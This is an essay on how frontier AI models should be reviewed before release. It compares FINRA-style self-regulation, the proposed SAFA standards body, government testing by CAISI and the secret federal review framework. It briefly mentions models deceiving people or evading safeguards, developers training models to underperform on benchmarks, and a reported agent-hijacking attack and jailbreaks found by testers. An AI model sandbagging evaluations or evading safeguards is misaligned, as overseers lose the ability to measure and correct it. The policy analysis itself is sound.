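At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would first write its tests in consultation with developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

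The early period leaves the most room for capture. A developer that helps to write the tests can steer them away from its own models' weaknesses, and a company that reaches the frontier two years later inherits tests it did not help to write. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or by when. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the plan needed a clear route from voluntary to mandatory testing and independent audits of compliance.

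Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. That power might be very useful in an emergency, but a cartel would also want it.

### How the plan lost its government backing

Most of Hassabis's competitors praised the plan. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk called it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Senator Dave McCormick also liked the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

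The new body was attractive partly because the alternative was unpredictable. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its best models, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. A company that had seen this might prefer almost any predictable reviewer, so the endorsements are weak evidence about whether the companies expected to control the new body.

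The Trump administration was working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers, but the order stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

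The three companies had already discussed a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The planned body, SAFA, would set rules for testing models before release, reporting accidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had explained how SAFA would enforce these rules. As far as press reports show, the companies had not announced its launch by early December.

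The people the companies considered for SAFA's top jobs included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. The companies had not yet approached everyone under discussion. The two possible scientific advisers were Elizabeth Barnes of METR, which SAFA might one day have to certify, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's own AI testing centre. Both know the subject extremely well, but if Christiano took the job he would have ties to a company under review, the body reviewing it and the government agency best placed to check that body.

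### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join and pay fees based partly on its revenue, trading and staff size. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Audit firms once refused to pay for an investigation by the board that supervised their peer reviews, but a brokerage that refused to pay FINRA would lose the membership it needs to stay in business.

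*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's governing board has 12 public governors, who may not have significant business ties to the industry, and 10 industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the ten, and small firms choose three of those seven. This prevents the largest brokerages from taking every industry seat. Nobody has yet promised a similar protection for an AI standards body.

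The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change or delete them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case against a brokerage if FINRA does nothing.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Mostly the industry | Probably the founding companies |
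| Who governs | 12 public and 10 industry governors | A board with an independent majority | Undecided |
| Who takes part | Almost every firm that sells securities to the public | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily | Undecided |
| Who can overrule it | The SEC, then the courts | A federal agency | Nobody in government |

SAFA would therefore copy FINRA's funding model but not the government oversight that makes that funding easier to defend. FINRA got its present structure only after the industry had captured its predecessor.

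### How dealers captured FINRA's predecessor

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began regulating brokers in 1939. In 1971 it also opened a stock market, Nasdaq, so it was policing the dealers its own market depended on. Each dealer quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and kept the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as small as 12.5 cents.

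In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers hardly ever quoted a price that ended in an odd number of eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Quoting in quarters kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Dealers in similar shares on the New York and American stock exchanges used all the eighths. Any Nasdaq dealer could have won business by offering a price one eighth better. Almost none did, so Christie and Schultz suspected an unspoken agreement.

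Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Intel, Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Christie and Schultz reported this in a second paper with Jeffrey Harris.

Sanford Grossman, Merton Miller and colleagues defended the dealers in *Clustering and Competition in Asset Markets* (1997), arguing that prices gather on round numbers in many markets without collusion. That may explain part of the pattern, but investigators also had recordings of phone calls in which dealers scolded others for narrowing the spread. The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing.

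The SEC's report on NASD, published that August, is more useful for judging AI proposals because it concerns the regulator. It found that NASD had seen signs of the pricing habit by 1990 but failed to investigate properly. NASD was also lax with dealers who refused to trade at their quoted prices or reported trades late. However, it put disproportionate effort into policing how a group of small firms, which the dealers disliked, used an automatic system for small orders. These firms used the system to trade against dealers who had been slow to update their prices. NASD also created unjustified obstacles for similar firms that applied to join.

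NASD was therefore too lenient with its leading members and too restrictive towards newcomers, even though it had its own professional staff throughout. Replacing rival reviewers with a central body would not be enough to prevent these errors. It would stop a single company from delaying a competitor by exaggerating a flaw, which is one danger of Musk's plan. But the leading companies might get what they wanted more easily, because they would have to influence only one organisation.

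Under its settlement with the SEC, NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry. It had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and it later sold Nasdaq. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The SEC also made new rules that let investors' orders compete with dealers' quotes. Nasdaq spreads then fell by roughly another 30%, more because of that competition than because of improvements in NASD's conduct.

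Christie and Schultz could catch the dealers because many thousands of quotes were public. SAFA would review far fewer models, and the companies would probably want most of the results kept confidential, so outside researchers would have very little data to work with.

### Is FINRA too lenient?

Critics think the reforms did not go far enough. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than spend the money needed to follow the rules.

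The consulting firm SLCG examined FINRA's then-new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". In the first year FINRA labeled no firms, though SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought should have been labeled. SLCG advises parties to securities lawsuits, so it may benefit from attention to bad brokers. FINRA also lets a firm avoid the label by dismissing some of its riskiest staff, so the empty list could mean the rule was working, but it is impossible to tell without knowing how many firms did this.

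*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that half found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were also about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. FINRA could presumably have barred more advisers with records. But the records came from FINRA's public database, and no evaluator of AI models publishes anything comparable.

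FINRA does use its heavier penalties. In 2019 it barred 348 people from the industry and expelled six firms. Some critics think it has too much power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) applies the decision to AI, explaining that if a developer needed a private body's approval to sell a model, refusal could cost the developer billions of dollars, and courts would insist that public officials make the final decision.

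A public majority on the board may protect less than it appears to, because the public members could acquire conflicts of interest of their own. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes this worry as "composition drift". It also proposes forbidding AI companies from paying for the work of defining what counts as safe, while still letting them pay for shared testing equipment. This division would be sensible if somebody else would fund the standards, but no government or foundation has offered to do so on the scale Hassabis has in mind.

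FINRA's record is mixed but clearly better than NASD's in the early 1990s. It is hard to separate the effects of changes to the board, the sale of Nasdaq and closer SEC oversight, because all three happened within about a decade.

### Why the threat of government matters

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the stock exchanges to regulate themselves while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how the threat of government intervention affects self-regulation.

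In the model, brokers compete for customers, and a self-regulator that serves the brokers decides how often to investigate them for fraud. Even honest brokers earn more when investigations are rare, because customers then have to pay a broker enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a broker can steal $10 from a customer, and an investigator will catch the theft with probability q. A broker who is caught loses both the $10 and the fee. Honesty then pays only if

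fee ≥ $10 × (1 − q)/q

If q is one half, the fee must be at least $10, and if q is one fifth, it must be at least $40. No broker can win customers by charging less, because customers would realise that a cheaper broker had a reason to steal. A self-regulator that investigates less therefore raises fees for the whole industry without the brokers having to discuss prices.

Now suppose the government will carry out extra investigations, at the industry's expense, whenever they would save customers more than they cost. If a government investigation costs $40, this happens once q falls below one half. The self-regulator can investigate more cheaply, so it sets q at exactly one half and the government never has to act. If each government investigation costs $160 instead, the self-regulator can let q fall to one quarter, and the fee rises to $30.

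DeMarzo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about self-regulation in general: a self-regulator facing the threat of government enforcement does just enough to keep the government out. So a body like SAFA would probably be only as strict as the companies expected the government to be without it. The history of auditing gives this some support, since firms accepted compulsory peer review only after the SEC threatened to inspect them itself.

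In AI, the threat of government intervention was strong in June 2026 but much weaker by September. President Trump has dismissed warnings about the dangers of AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported, and the White House was leaving the companies to act first. Such a threat makes a self-regulator stricter only if strictness reliably averts it. The June intervention was also a poor example of the threat in the model, because officials acted without published rules and Anthropic could not have known in May which tests would have kept its models on the market.

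Thomas suggests a more predictable version, in which a government supervisor could ask the self-regulator for a rule on a particular danger by a fixed date, and write its own rule if the response was inadequate. The SEC and the federal energy regulator each have part of this power over the private bodies they supervise.

The government may not limit itself to a backup role, though. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the self-regulators' rules and punishments, and Frazier fears that an AI body would lose its speed in the same way. He would rather have several specialised private evaluators, each answering to the agency with expertise in its field, and leave decisions to block a model to the government. The model by DeMarzo and colleagues explains why a self-regulator would be too easy on its members, but every broker in it is already a member, so it doesn't show how to stop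 members from shutting others out.

### Who counts as a frontier developer?

Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses the complaint that safety reviews raise rivals' costs. A start-up with a modest model would avoid the expense and delay of a review. But the exemption would end just as the start-up became a serious competitor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that compliance requires, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes, while a company crossing the threshold for the first time would have to hire them.

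Suppose five companies have models above the threshold this year, and progress will lift ten more over it next year. All ten newcomers will need a review unless the body raises the threshold to keep pace with the best models. Safety is a good reason to leave the threshold where it is, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because better models exist. But incumbents that wanted to burden the newcomers would also leave it there, much as railways could welcome truck weight limits that also protected roads.

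Thomas would move the decision from the companies to the government supervisor. For now he would count any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is easy to verify, but it measures the computation used in training, not the model's ability. A company could stay below it by distilling a strong model from a competitor's answers with relatively little computation. Hassabis's benchmarks would reveal that model's ability, unless the company trained it to do badly on them. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which might make some developers less inclined to hide what their models can do.

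Developers of open-weight models have particular reasons to worry. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on serious faults discovered after release, but they cannot recall an open-weight model to fix it. A test that took this into account would justifiably be harder on open-weight models, but it would also benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Hassabis offers open-source developers representation on the board. Under Thomas's design, companies that deploy open-weight models would have no part in the self-regulator and would answer directly to its supervisor, so at least their competitors would not write their rules.

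SAFA's founders do not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, according to 李. That would spare those companies some early trouble, but the standards could be settled by the time they have to meet them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he objected only to who would write the guardrails.

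### Protection from Chinese models

A harsher version of the charge is that American developers want rules because Chinese developers are undercutting them. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. If the review became compulsory, a Chinese developer's frontier models would have to pass a review by a body that its American competitors fund before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

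The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, after months of private briefings. Three days later the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones and set off a fall in AI shares. Kimi K3 therefore cannot have prompted the essay, though earlier Chinese competition may have influenced him. The release may well have affected the government's plan. Officials sped up their work after it, according to Claims Journal, although Sacks drew the opposite lesson and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over approvals.

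Safety is also a reason to include Chinese models, because testing only American ones does little good if a dangerous Chinese model is free to download. To separate this motive from the commercial one, a neutral laboratory could test the same models with their names removed. The comparison would show whether Chinese models fail more often under the body's own testers than under the laboratory's. Nobody has proposed such a check.

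### Should perplexity set the limit?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to disagree about how to measure AI ability. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

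Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N continuations that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave each correct continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower score. Perplexity is easy to compute and needs no human judges, and scores have improved fairly steadily as models have grown.

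Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

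Kaplan's technical objections look strong. A developer could also deliberately worsen a model's score with a little extra training at the end, without losing most of the model's useful abilities. Scores are hard to compare across companies, too, because models divide text into pieces differently, though scoring per character would help.

Both companies have a stake in which measure is chosen. A limit on perplexity would most constrain the developer that relied most on predicting text, and would leave more room for one that was especially good at reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know enough about either company's methods to say which of them it would favour, so there is no good evidence that either position is self-serving. But the companies can make a fair guess, so if SAFA had to choose between the measures, its founders would understand how the rule would affect them better than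 the other participants did.

### Who makes the accusation

Accusing a company of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His complaint supported the administration's wish for less regulation. Huang sells the chips that every developer needs, so a slowdown could cost Nvidia a great deal, and Zuckerberg's company might one day have to submit its models to the body he opposed. The draft order has stalled, and their opposition has so far helped produce a plan that has no government oversight and is more open to capture than the one they resisted.

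Other critics want stricter control. Hanley and Rao, who called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, also proposed a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Opinion has shifted even among conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that a FINRA for AI may be the right approach, a year after the Examiner published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies.

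An accuser's motive doesn't settle whether the accusation is true, just as Google's doesn't settle whether Hassabis's plan is good. The companies' concessions are better evidence. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could let a public authority set the threshold for review, and accept that it might sometimes exempt a competitor but require review of one of them.

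## Would testing by government avoid capture?

Government testers have no model to sell and need no fees from developers, so they avoid the conflicts of interest that most private reviewers have. Musk objects that officials don't understand the models well enough to judge them. Officials can also use a review to reward or punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Can officials judge a frontier model?

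Musk is right that most of the experts work in the private sector. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight there, and private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). But Hatheway argues for independent institutes with their own computers, funded by public and charitable money, not for companies testing each other.

Government teams have nonetheless found flaws that developers missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models under voluntary agreements. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The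 attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers also found a jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts themselves in September 2025 and chose which findings to describe, but neither had much reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. By the end of 2025, the UK institute had tested more than 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried to break.

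Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is harder than finding a jailbreak, and Musk doubts officials can do it. But developers have no settled method for it either. Officials know more than the companies about some dangers, because the relevant facts are classified. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons, because a private company cannot easily check a model's answers about those weapons alone.

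Money is a more serious limit than talent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, while Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) puts it at $15 million. Both figures are far below the $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months. CAISI's workload has also grown. It already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). xAI agreed to the testing even though Musk questions the judgement of such officials.

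A tester this short of money will probably rely on what developers tell it, which is how the softer kind of capture begins. Hatheway also notes that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Because CAISI is supposed to help American companies, it may hesitate to embarrass them.

### CAISI's missing director

CAISI lost two directors within four months in 2026. The administration removed the first, Collin Burns, in April after less than a week, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

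The objection may have been reasonable. Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, and from its competitors. Barring him only from reviews of Anthropic's models would not have solved the problem, because he could also have helped Anthropic by judging OpenAI's models too harshly. But someone who has never worked for a frontier developer is less likely to know how these models work.

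The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so it may have objected to the company rather than to the conflict of interest. Checking whether it also turned away candidates from OpenAI or xAI would be the way to tell. A published rule on how long someone must wait between working for a developer and testing models would make this easier to judge, because officials would have to apply it to everyone.

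Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head in early November. By then its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence."

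CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on the models it reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story that says administration officials told CAISI to pause the reports while they carried out the president's June order on AI. In November two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics told ABC News they feared that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. If they did, the industry would have captured the tester through political control, even if CAISI's own staff remained independent.

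### A secret review

Trump created the current US review with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may volunteer a powerful new model, giving the government up to 30 days with it before they share it with other trusted partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order assigned the design details to a group led by the National Security Agency (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

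The administration finished this framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies on it three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the tests of hacking ability would be classified. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings.

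More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and quickly received 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret on 13 October.

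Secret test questions are harder to game, and a published test of hacking ability might teach people how to hack. These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they don't justify hiding which models need a review, how long the review lasts or how a company can dispute the result.

Secrecy about the rules favours the companies that attended the briefings. They can plan a launch around the review, while an entrant has to guess whether its model is covered. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part. This advantage doesn't prove that the incumbents wrote the rules, and Semafor also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting.

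### What happens to a company that refuses?

The order itself imposes no consequences and explicitly creates no licence or permit. Just Security published an argument that the order could not have created a compulsory permit, because that would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

In practice, refusing could be risky. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market. Two weeks after that, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until 8 July for approval of a full launch. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the review voluntary in name only. The think tank usually opposes the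 administration, but its account of OpenAI's behaviour relies on OpenAI's own statements. It has less evidence about how the government would treat a company that only declined a review, since no such case is publicly known.

On 29 September the government added a second voluntary arrangement. Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that the companies should set up:

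- controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It doesn't oblige anyone to publish an audit and has no penalties (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026), though a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. If a company chooses and pays its outside auditor, that auditor could also turn out like Gujarat's pollution auditors.

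### The restrictions on Anthropic

Political misuse of a review differs from capture because the official serves a political aim, such as punishing a critic, rather than a company, and may hurt the whole industry in the process. A remedy for capture can make political misuse worse. For example, putting a tester under the president's direct control might protect it from companies, but would also make it easier for the president to use the tester against them.

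The action against Anthropic in June is the best case for studying the difference. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led to their suspension worldwide. Sexton writes that the government acted after another company found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and reported it to officials. The restriction had a plausible security reason, because the models were unusually good at hacking and a foreign attacker who got past the safeguards could have used that ability.

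There were also reasons for suspicion. The officials who got the warning had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, according to Sexton, but stayed on sale. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not explain what had made the models safe. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is doubtful that export law covered the case, partly because the administration had repealed the rule that would have brought model weights under export controls.

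Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument in September.

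The June order may also have been retaliation, but the evidence does not prove political bias. The comparison with GPT-5.5 would be strong evidence if the two models were equally dangerous, but Sexton's source for their similarity is an article about which one writes software better. The treatment of GPT-5.6 weakens the case for retaliation. OpenAI had better relations with the administration, yet it waited 12 days for a full launch, while Anthropic lost about two and a half weeks. Anthropic still fared worse, since it had to withdraw models that customers were already using, and it received an order while OpenAI received a request.

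The episode is also relevant to Musk's plan. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Amazon, which develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, raised an alarm, and within days the government had taken Anthropic's product off the market. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted this result, and it probably lost money, since it invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. But a less friendly competitor could have raised the same alarm, and the government did not need a neutral tester to confirm that the flaw was serious before it acted.

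### Three designs for a government gate

Congress could replace these improvised decisions with a formal process. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency for AI, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block releases from its first day, Axios reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign to publish the framework, offers a more detailed plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Sexton, of the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that every frontier model should have to pass a review before release. He would accept reviews by CAISI or by government-licensed private auditors.

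| Design | Who could stop a model | Developers' easiest way in | Politicians' easiest way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | The agency | Supplying its experts and information | Appointing its leaders |
| ARI's blueprint | Named senior officials, subject to the courts | Shaping the minimum standards | Short emergency orders |
| Third Way, using CAISI | CAISI | Supplying its experts and information | Pressure on the Commerce Department |
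| Third Way, using licensed auditors | The commerce secretary, under current bills | Paying the auditors | The secretary's choice of whom to stop |

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI agency, had too few engineers and let Boeing's employees do much of its work. An AI agency with CAISI's budget would be tempted to rely on developers' employees in the same way. The agency would also benefit Anthropic in one respect, because smaller developers would find certification harder than Anthropic would.

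Sexton would give CAISI at least $100 million a year, whichever type of reviewer Congress chose. He wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible. He worries that a government agency could take years to review a product that developers update every few months. Private auditors might be faster, but he warns that they could become rubber stamps because developers would pay them.

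Using auditors wouldn't keep politicians out either. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, an auditor that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decides whether to act. Sexton mainly objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

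ARI's blueprint has the most safeguards against capture by developers. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If good private auditors emerged, a developer could choose one, but the government would also examine the same risks. Later, the government might assign a second auditor to do this instead. A marked difference between the two reports would trigger a review. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate and face limits on taking jobs at the companies they examine.

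Some of the government's examiners would watch each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve's staff do at the largest banks. That model is risky. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found them too deferential to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating examiners would help, though perhaps not if they rotated only every three years.

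Standards are another weak point. Under ARI's plan, the government alone would write them, but a developer that demonstrated a stronger safeguard could prompt the regulator to require it of everyone. This would reward real progress, but it would also let an incumbent that had already paid for an expensive safeguard raise its rivals' costs. The plan limits the damage by covering only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations.

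The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any gate, whatever its details. It argues that a power to block releases will inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, and it prefers voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release. But CAISI's testing was voluntary in June, and the government still stopped Anthropic's models, using a law written for other purposes. Without a formal gate, the government would keep that power, with fewer rules on its use.

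ARI proposes that emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its action against Anthropic in court by 15 June or let the models return. The judge would have needed an expert, preferably one who worked for neither the government nor an AI developer, to say how serious the jailbreak was.

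## Which arrangements keep a review independent?

Everyone who might review a frontier model has some reason to bias the findings. Rivals want customers, paid evaluators want repeat business, and officials answer to politicians. A review's independence therefore depends on rules that make it hard for reviewers to act on those interests.

### Separating the finder from the decider

Rivals may be good at finding dangerous flaws, but a neutral body should check their reports and decide how much each flaw matters. Under Musk's plan, the company that finds a flaw also issues the warning.

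Ayres and Braithwaite suggested in a footnote to *Tripartism* (1991) that governments might delegate some regulatory tasks to a company's competitors, as long as the government stepped in if delegation failed. For AI, the delegated task would be finding flaws. This would make exclusionary errors less likely, since a rival could no longer delay a launch just by complaining. It would not stop a rival from keeping quiet about a flaw it finds, and companies could still capture the neutral body. The conditions in the table address those problems.

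| Condition | Error it mainly reduces | Best support | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns the tester | Lenient | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Fairly strong |
| A common pool pays the tester | Lenient | Bond ratings, supplier audits | Moderate |
| The tester has guaranteed access and time | Lenient | Investigations of the 737 MAX | Moderate |
| The developer cannot veto publication | Lenient | Antidepressant trials | Moderate |
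| A second tester repeats a sample | Both | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Fairly strong for measurements, weak for judgements |
| Testers with ties step aside and wait before changing jobs | Both | Supplier audits | Weak |
| Reviewers pay for concealing flaws and for false alarms | Both, with separate penalties | Economic theory | Weak |
| A government can overrule or replace the reviewer | Both | Nuclear power, auditing, stockbroking | Moderate |
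| The developer can appeal | Exclusionary | Court cases about peer review | Weak |

### Choosing and paying the tester

A public authority could keep a list of qualified evaluators and pick one at random for each new model. Developers would then lobby over who got onto the list, and might object to a strict evaluator by claiming it could leak secrets. Publishing every objection, with the reasons, would make it harder to use secrecy as a pretext. The Gujarat trial of environmental auditors is good evidence for random assignment, although it also changed how the auditors were paid and added repeat checks of their work, so the results can't be credited to assignment alone.

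Every frontier developer could pay a levy into a common pool that funds the testing, and the evaluator would get the same fee whatever it found. A developer could still influence the evaluator through a side deal, such as a consulting contract with the evaluator's parent company, so the rules would have to cover the whole corporate group. A developer could also threaten to stop paying. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that tie funding to model access, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one.

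### Access and time

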